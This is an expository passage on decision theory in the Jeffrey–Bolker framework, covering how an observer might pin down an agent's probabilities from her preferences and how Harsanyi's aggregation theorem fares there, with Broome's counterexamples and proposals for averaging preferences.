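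This is the improvement that G would make to F, weighted by the probability of F. Unlike the desirability of an ordinary proposition, it contains a probability that does not cancel when we change the representation.

In the conditional "if things don't turn out neutral, they will turn out well", F is "Good or Bad" and G is Good. F has probability 1/2 and desirability 0 in every representation, so the conditional is worth half as much as Good.

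| c | Desirability of the conditional | Ordinary proposition that is equally welcome |
|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 1 | Good or a quarter of Neutral |
| 0 | 1/2 | Good or half of Neutral |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | Good or three quarters of Neutral |

The agent's answer to one question, about which of the propositions on the right is as welcome as the conditional, would determine c.

This works only if a conditional isn't an ordinary proposition. Logic textbooks usually treat "if F, then G" as false only when F is true and G is false. On that reading, the conditional in the example is "Good or Neutral", which already has a place in the ranking. Bradley instead sets the probability of "if F, then G" equal to the probability of G given F, a principle known as Adams' thesis. David Lewis and others proved that the thesis conflicts with treating conditionals as ordinary propositions with ordinary probabilities.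 Many philosophers concluded that the thesis is false. Bradley thinks the thesis fits the way people reason with conditionals, so he gives up the ordinary logic of conditionals.

The theorem also needs a very rich set of prospects. For any two desirabilities, there must be a prospect whose desirability is their sum. Taken literally, this means desirability has no upper or lower limit, though Bradley notes that a more complicated proof could assume less. Another condition repeats an assumption from Bradley's reconstruction of Ramsey, that any misfortune has some version that would be as welcome as the best news, which Bradley admits is not a weak assumption.

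Savage's acts are conditionals of this kind, with one consequence for each state. Bradley's theory improves on Savage's in one respect, because it doesn't require wine to be worth the same whether or not the journal accepts Eve's paper. But Bradley accepts that an agent's choices reflect her attitudes to conditionals only indirectly. An observer who wants to use those attitudes as evidence will again have to ask her about them.

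### Known odds and observed frequencies

The observer can work out c if he knows that a trusted source has told the agent the chance of Good, and he assumes that her probability matches it. The odds on the coin would not help him, because every representation gives the coin the same odds. He needs the odds of something she hopes for or fears, but that is where wishful thinking is most likely to make her probability differ from the chance she was told.

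The observer could also convince the agent that Good and Bad are equally likely, and see whether her preferences change. If c is 0, she already thought so, and remains indifferent between "Good or Bad" and Neutral. If c is 1/2, she will now prefer Neutral, because for her Bad is three times as bad as Good is good. This is consistent with the earlier result about learning, because the announcement multiplies her probabilities by different factors in the two cases. The test depends on her believing him, and few people could credibly tell someone how likely her life is to go well.

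Watching how Eve responds to frequencies is less informative than it sounds. Suppose she sees the journal accept or reject a hundred other papers, which matter to her only as evidence about her own. In one representation, she assigns acceptance a desirability of 1 and an initial probability of 1/2, assigns rejection a desirability of −1, and treats her paper as being like the others. If 25 of the hundred are accepted, her probability that her own paper will be accepted becomes about 1/4, and if 75 are accepted, it becomes about 3/4.

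With c = 1/2, the transformation multiplies the probability of acceptance by 3/2 and that of rejection by 1/2 before we normalise, so her odds of acceptance are always three times as high as in the other representation. Her probability is about 1/2 after 25 acceptances and about 9/10 after 75. She takes the figures into account but remains optimistic about her own paper, and further data about other papers never removes the difference. Her preferences are the same in both representations at every stage.

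To fix c, the observer has to assume that the author's probability for her own paper ends up close to the observed frequency. This assumption excludes both a vain author and one who has good reason to think her paper is better than most.

### Assuming that acts are independent of states

Observers often assume that an agent's choice tells her nothing about the state of the world. In Demski's example, this means that the path and the world are independent. The four combinations have probability 1/4 each and desirabilities of 1 and −1 in L-world (for left and right) and −0.5 and 0.5 in R-world. After a transformation with parameter c,

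P'(Left and L-world) = (1 + c)/4

P'(Left) = (1 + c)/4 + (1 − c/2)/4 = 1/2 + c/8

P'(L-world) = (1 + c)/4 + (1 − c)/4 = 1/2.

Independence requires the first of these to be the product of the other two:

(1 + c)/4 = 1/4 + c/16.

This simplifies to 3c = 0, so c must be 0. The observer doesn't need the traveller's probability for her own choice, which Spohn and Levi would say the traveller doesn't have. We get the same answer if we require only that L-world is equally likely given Left and given Right.

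With other payoffs, path and world can be independent for more than one value of c. Suppose left is worth 1.25 in L-world and −0.25 in R-world, and right is worth −0.25 in L-world and −0.75 in R-world, again with equal probabilities. With c = 1, the four probabilities, in the same order, become 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Left and L-world each have a probability of 3/4, and the probability of both is 9/16, so path and world are independent, as they are with c = 0. An observer who assumed independence would therefore still not know whether c is 0 or 1.

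The assumption is about the agent's beliefs, so the observer has to know something about them before he starts. It can fail even when the act has no influence on the state. Bradley points out that if you learn someone is going to take the bus, you may infer that he knows it is reliable, and so think he is less likely to be late.

Assumptions about evidence can determine c in a similar way. Bradley once heard that a magpie with young in its nest may dive-bomb anyone who disturbs it. This raised his probability of an attack if there were young in the nest, but gave him no reason to change his mind about whether there were any. Let Neutral be the proposition that there are no young, Good that there are young and the magpie stays calm, and Bad that there are young and it attacks. Suppose the warning changes the probabilities of Good, Neutral and Bad from 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8.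 With c = 1/2, the same factors change 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8 to 3/14, 4/7 and 3/14, so the agent becomes more confident that there are no young. If the observer is sure that the warning should leave the probability of Neutral at 1/2, and that the agent reacts as she should, he can conclude that c = 0.

No general rule determines which beliefs a piece of evidence leaves unchanged. Bradley's *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (2005) argues that a change in one belief can be a good reason to change the conditional beliefs that the updating rules hold fixed. Jeffrey agreed that judging whether they stay fixed in a particular case "is no formal matter".

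### When a wrong choice does harm

If the observer only wants to predict which of two propositions the agent would prefer, before or after she conditions on new information, he can use whichever representation is most convenient, because they all give the same answer. The choice of representation matters when he applies the numbers to prospects that were not in her ranking.

Suppose she is unconscious and a surgeon has to decide for her. Without an operation, things will stay Neutral. An operation has a known chance x of bringing about Good, and otherwise brings about Bad. It is worth having if x·V'(Good) + (1 − x)·V'(Bad) is positive, which works out as

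x > (1 + c)/2.

The operation needs a chance of success above 1/2 if c is 0, above 3/4 if c is 1/2, and above 1/4 if c is −1/2. A surgeon who assumed that c was 0 would operate at a 60% chance of success. If c were 1/2, this would be a mistake, even if he had predicted thousands of her preferences between propositions without an error.

Treating the inferred probabilities as information about the world is also risky. Suppose a second traveller reaches the fork and sees the first, who knows the country well, go left. If he assumes she has the probabilities that Demski obtained by rotation, he will give R-world a probability of about 0.75, its probability given that she goes left. Using the original desirabilities as his own, he calculates that left is worth about −0.13 and right about 0.13, so he goes right. But if she actually regards path and world as independent, her choice is no evidence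 about the world, so he should still think the two worlds equally likely and follow her left.

He mistakenly combined probabilities from one representation with desirabilities from another. He would have been safe if he had also used her rotated desirabilities, but he has no reason to adopt them if he doesn't share them.

The harm that choosing the wrong representation can do depends on the range of c. If the agent's ranking includes the two slivers described earlier, c is so close to 0 that the minimum chance of success the surgeon should require is between 0.495 and 0.505, whichever representation he uses.

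## Adding up the preferences of several people

Unlike the surgeon, who decided for one patient, a government decides for millions of people, who differ in both their beliefs and their desires. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a government's ranking of prospects meets a few conditions that seem hard to reject, it must rank them by adding up people's utilities. Harsanyi assumed the familiar kind of utility, which is unique once we choose a zero and a unit. Broome asked how much of the theorem still holds in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, where choosing a zero and a unit may not be enough to fix people's utilities.

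### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that society's preferences, which rank the same prospects by how good they are overall, satisfy them too. It also assumes the Pareto condition: if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too, and if someone prefers A to B while nobody prefers B to A, society prefers A. The utilities can then be scaled so that society's utility is the sum of the individual utilities.

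A coin toss shows where the adding comes from. Write (1, 0) for an outcome that gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben a utility of 0. If a fair coin decides between (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of them has an expected utility of 1/2. The same is true if it decides between (1, 1) and (0, 0). Ann and Ben are both indifferent between these gambles, so society must be as well. If S is society's utility and S(0, 0) = 0, it follows that

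S(1, 1) = S(1, 0) + S(0, 1).

So society can't prefer the second gamble on the ground that it always leaves Ann and Ben equally well off. In *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, Bradley (2022) counts this insensitivity to inequality as one of the two most important criticisms of such theorems.

The argument also requires Ann, Ben and society to agree that the coin is fair. Harsanyi took probabilities to be objective and known to everyone. Later proofs allow each person to have their own probabilities, but Broome points out that they all show that society can meet the conditions only if everyone agrees about the probability of every event. Since people rarely do, the conditions usually conflict.

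*Preference Aggregation after Harsanyi* (Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, 2008) surveys the methods for combining preferences and the conditions they can satisfy. One of its examples, taken from Howard Raiffa, shows how disagreement causes trouble. Two experts compare two options whose results depend on which of two states is actual.

| | Probabilities of the states | Utilities of option 1 | Utilities of option 2 |
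|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.2, 0.8 | 1, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Second expert | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both experts give option 1 an expected utility of 0.6 and option 2 an expected utility of 0.8, so both prefer option 2. But someone who averages their probabilities and utilities separately will choose option 1. Raiffa thought a decision-maker should be willing to do this, because the experts agree only by accident. Each of their disagreements about the facts happens to offset a disagreement about values.

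One could therefore restrict the Pareto condition to final outcomes, which people value for their own sake, and let society ignore unanimous preferences that depend on conflicting beliefs. Jeffrey's theory has no final outcomes, which is one reason Broome tested the theorem in it.

### Total values add, but desirabilities may not

Broome assumes that every person's ranking and society's ranking satisfy Bolker's axioms, and he sets the desirability of T at zero in each. He also requires people's preferences to have a limited independence from each other. For each person, some proposition must be good or bad news for her but exactly as desirable as T for everyone else.

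Given these assumptions and the Pareto condition, Broome proves that society's total value is a weighted sum of individual total values:

Q(society) = e₁Q₁ + e₂Q₂ + … + eₕQₕ,

where h is the number of people and all the weights are positive. The idea of the proof is to take any proposition A and cancel its total value for each person in turn, by adding a suitable amount of something that only she cares about. (If the pieces don't fit together, we can shrink everything in proportion.) The result is level with T for everyone, so by the Pareto condition it is level with T for society. A's total value for society must therefore cancel the total values of the added pieces, which makes it a fixed combination of A's total values for the individuals.

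We get society's desirability by dividing society's Q by its probability. If everyone has the same probability function P, dividing by P turns each person's Q into that person's V, and society's desirability is a weighted sum of individual desirabilities. If the probabilities differ, the division doesn't produce such a sum. Broome proves that the social ranking can be a sum of desirabilities if admissible transformations can make everyone's probabilities, including society's, the same. He says that this condition is also necessary, but doesn't give the proof.

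The Pareto condition forces some agreement. Suppose everyone finds N level with T, but Ann and society disagree about its probability. We can then find another proposition M, also level with T for everyone, that society thinks is as probable as N but Ann does not. If we join a piece of N to something that only Ann cares about, and separately join a matching piece of M to the same thing, Ann will prefer one result to the other. Everyone else will be indifferent, and so will society, which violates the Pareto condition. So all must agree about the probability of anything that is neither good nor bad news for anyone, which is also a probability that no transformation can change.

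To guarantee agreement about everything else, Broome makes two much stronger assumptions:

- **Independence.** For any person and any proposition A, some proposition is exactly as welcome to her as A and level with T for everyone else.
- **Unboundedness.** Everyone's desirabilities are unbounded both above and below.

Broome finds neither assumption very plausible. Almost everyone would rank a nuclear war near the bottom, but independence requires something that is just as bad for one person and that everyone else is indifferent to. Unboundedness is the large coincidence mentioned earlier. Broome doubts that weaker assumptions would be simple and general enough to be interesting. By contrast, when probabilities are objective, Peter Fishburn's proof of Harsanyi's theorem needs only the minimal independence of the earlier result.

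### A society with tilted probabilities

Broome's first counterexample satisfies independence but not unboundedness. Suppose a pointer will stop somewhere between 0 and 1. Ann and Ben both think every position equally likely, and each cares only about which quarter it stops in. Let P be their shared probability. Society's numbers are

Q(society) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2

P(society) = P + (Q₁ − Q₂)/4,

where Q₁ is Ann's total value and Q₂ is Ben's. Society therefore gives extra probability to what Ann likes and Ben dislikes.

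| Where the pointer stops | Ann's V | Ben's V | Ann's and Ben's P | Society's P | Society's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | −1 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1 |
| Second quarter | −1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Third quarter | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Fourth quarter | 1 | −1 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Lower half | −1 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 | −2/3 |
| Upper half | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 2/5 |
| Middle half | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 2/3 |

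If a proposition has desirability u₁ for Ann and u₂ for Ben, its total values are Pu₁ and Pu₂. Dividing society's total value by its probability cancels P and gives

V(society) = [(u₁ + u₂)/2] / [1 + (u₁ − u₂)/4] = 2(u₁ + u₂)/(4 + u₁ − u₂).

Society's desirability thus depends only on u₁ and u₂, so if Ann and Ben are both indifferent between two propositions, society is too. It also increases with each of them. Its partial derivatives are (8 − 4u₂)/(4 + u₁ − u₂)² with respect to u₁ and (8 + 4u₁)/(4 + u₁ − u₂)² with respect to u₂, and both are positive because u₁ and u₂ lie between −1 and 1. The Pareto condition therefore holds.

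But no probability is admissible for Ann, Ben and society at once. Ann's admissible probabilities have the form P + cQ₁ and Ben's have the form P + eQ₂. Since Q₁ and Q₂ are not proportional, these can be equal only if c and e are both zero, which leaves P. (An observer who knew that Ann and Ben had the same beliefs could therefore work out those beliefs from their two rankings, as he could from the rankings of one person with two different sets of desires.) Society's admissible probabilities are P + (Q₁ − Q₂)/4 + k(Q₁ + Q₂)/2. These never equal P, because removing Q₁ requires k = −1/2 and removing Q₂ requires k = 1/2.

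We can also check directly that no admissible transformations turn society's desirability into the sum of Ann's and Ben's. Suppose some did, with T still at zero for everyone. Society is indifferent between T and each of the second and fourth quarters, so Ann's and Ben's new desirabilities must add up to zero in each of these quarters. The first and third quarters use the same four numbers as the second and fourth, namely Ann's for her good and bad quarters and Ben's for his. Society's new desirabilities for the first and third quarters must therefore also add up to zero. A transformation with parameter c changes these desirabilities from −1 and 1 to −a/(1 − c) and a/(1 + c), so c must be zero.

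Society's scale can then change only its unit, so we can keep the old one. The upper half is worth 0 to Ben and 2/5 to society, so Ann's new desirability for her good quarters must be 2/5. The middle half is worth 0 to Ann and 2/3 to society, so Ben's new desirability for his good quarters must be 2/3. In the third quarter these add up to 16/15, but society's desirability there is 1.

This is not the only society that meets the conditions for Ann and Ben. If we replace its probabilities with theirs and keep its total values, we get an untilted society that has desirability (u₁ + u₂)/2 and meets all the same conditions. The two societies' preferences differ, since the untilted one is indifferent between the upper half, which is good for Ann, and the middle half, which is good for Ben, while the tilted one prefers the middle half.

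### Why more freedom makes the theorem harder to prove

Broome had expected the opposite, because having more utility functions available for each person should make it easier to find some that add up to a utility function for society.

But the extra freedom comes from leaving out gambles that assign arbitrary outcomes to the two sides of a coin. Without them, there are fewer unanimous preferences for society to respect, so the Pareto condition admits societies that it would otherwise exclude. Suppose Ann, Ben and society all ranked such gambles and thought the coin fair, and Ann and Ben valued outcomes as in the table. "Third quarter if heads, first quarter if tails" would be worth 0 to both Ann and Ben, so society would have to value it at 0 too, which again fixes society's c at zero. "Upper half if heads, middle half if tails" and "third quarter if heads, T if tails" would each be worth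 1/2 to both Ann and Ben. But the tilted society would value the first at 8/15 and the second at 1/2, which violates the Pareto condition.

Broome therefore suspects that society has to add utilities only because Harsanyi's theorem requires it to respect unanimous preferences about gambles that are causally impossible. This is a good reason for caution but not a refutation, since someone who thinks Ann and Ben can sensibly compare imaginary gambles may also think that society should respect the comparison.

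### Averaging the vectors

If total values always add, perhaps a group should combine its members' arrows in the plane of P and Q. Demski suggested this in a comment as a way for cooperating agents to merge their preferences, without working out the details. The group's probability would be the average of its members' probabilities, and its total value would be the average of their total values.

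The proposal has an advantage over averaging probabilities and desirabilities separately, which can give different answers to the same question. In an example from Hild and colleagues, a couple must either share a dessert or have none, and having none is worth 0 to both. Dessert means ice cream or pie. She gives ice cream a probability of 1/4 and a desirability of −16, and pie a probability of 3/4 and a desirability of 16, so dessert is worth 8 to her. He gives ice cream a probability of 3/4 and a desirability of 16, and pie a probability of 1/4 and a desirability of −32, so dessert is worth 4 to him.

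Adding the couple's desirabilities for dessert gives 12, so they should have it. But if we first add their desirabilities for ice cream and for pie separately, we get 0 and −16. The couple's average probability for each is 1/2, so dessert is now worth −8 and they should go without. Hild and colleagues show that dividing ice cream into chocolate and vanilla can bring the value back to 12, and that the reversals can continue endlessly. They had already described this problem, which they call flipping, in *Flipping and ex post aggregation* (2003). Flipping would stop if the options were complete descriptions of the world, but nobody can assess those.

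Averaging vectors avoids flipping because P and Q are both additive. Given dessert, ice cream and pie have total values of −4 and 12 for her, and 12 and −8 for him. These four values add up to 12 however finely we divide the possibilities. Averaging halves the sum to 6, which only changes the unit, provided that both people give dessert the same probability. The averaged P and Q are always those of a coherent agent.

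However, the average depends on how we represent each person. If we represent Ann with c = 1/2 and Ben with c = −1/2, the average of their probabilities is P + (Q₁ − Q₂)/4, and the average of their total values is (Q₁ + Q₂)/2. These averages give Broome's tilted society. If we represent both of them with c = 0, we get the untilted one. Ann's and Ben's preferences are the same in both cases, so they do not determine what the group should prefer. Under Harsanyi's theorem, we already have to decide how Ann's unit of utility compares with Ben's, and here we must also choose an angle for each of them.

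Averaging can also violate the Pareto condition. For two people,

V(group) = (P₁V₁ + P₂V₂)/(P₁ + P₂),

so for each proposition, the person who thinks it more probable has more influence. Suppose Ann and Ben are competing for a grant, and that "Ann wins" has desirability 1 for her and −1 for him, whether the decision comes in spring or autumn. Ann gives "Ann wins in spring" a probability of 0.2 and "Ann wins in autumn" a probability of 0.1, and Ben has these the other way round. The group's desirability is then 1/3 for spring and −1/3 for autumn, although neither Ann nor Ben minds which it is. Even if a spring decision were slightly worse for both, at 0.9 and −1.1, the group would still prefer it, with a desirability of about 0.23.

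Choosing different angles would not remove this disagreement, because equally desirable propositions keep the same ratio of probabilities in every representation. Broome's proof implies that, under the Pareto condition, each person's probability function can differ from society's only by a fixed combination of everyone's total values. The tilted society satisfies this requirement, but most ordinary disagreements about the facts do not.

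The proposal works better for its original purpose of choosing a joint policy. If the members agree on the probability of each available policy, the group's desirability for a policy is the plain average of the members' desirabilities, so the group never ranks one policy above another that everyone prefers. When evidence arrives, influence shifts toward those who expected it. If Ann gave the evidence a probability of 0.8 and Ben gave it 0.2, Ann will have four times as much influence as Ben over policies whose probability they still agree on. Demski mentions a similar result by Andrew Critch, which says that when people with different beliefs combine their preferences, the weights on their utilities have to change as they learn.

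Broome's second counterexample is also an average of vectors. The probability density at position x is 1/2 + x for one person and 3/2 − x for the other, and society's probabilities and total values are the averages of theirs. Both people have unbounded preferences, so no transformation can change their probabilities. This society satisfies the Pareto condition, but its ranking is not a sum of desirabilities, and no other social ranking for these two people could be one.

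### Other ways out

Most later work keeps Savage's framework and weakens the Pareto condition. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler adapt Harsanyi's condition on unanimous indifference so that society's utility is a linear combination of individual utilities, and its probability a linear combination of individual probabilities. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) use a weaker condition that still makes society add utilities but doesn't restrict its beliefs. Neither approach transfers easily to Jeffrey's theory, which has no separate class of consequences to which utilities apply. *Axiomatic Bayesian Utilitarianism* (Bradley 2003) considers Jeffrey and Bolker's framework alongside Savage's, and *Bayesian utilitarianism and probability homogeneity* (Bradley 2005) returns to the question of agreement in probabilities.

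Broome's solution is to apply the theorem to what is good for people instead of what they prefer. In his view, whether one uncertain prospect is better for Ann than another depends on probabilities that are the same for everyone, not on her personal opinions. This guarantees agreement about probabilities, so only the minimal independence condition is needed. This seems the most defensible version of the theorem in Jeffrey's theory, but it does not help a government that knows only what people prefer and must find the shared probabilities elsewhere.

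Bradley's 2022 paper also concerns what is good for people, and weakens both the Pareto condition and the requirements of rationality. He still finds that an impartial evaluator must be neutral towards uncertainty about well-being. But he assumes that the evaluator can rank every possible distribution of well-being across people and states. Broome suspected that such a rich set of prospects forces society to add utilities.
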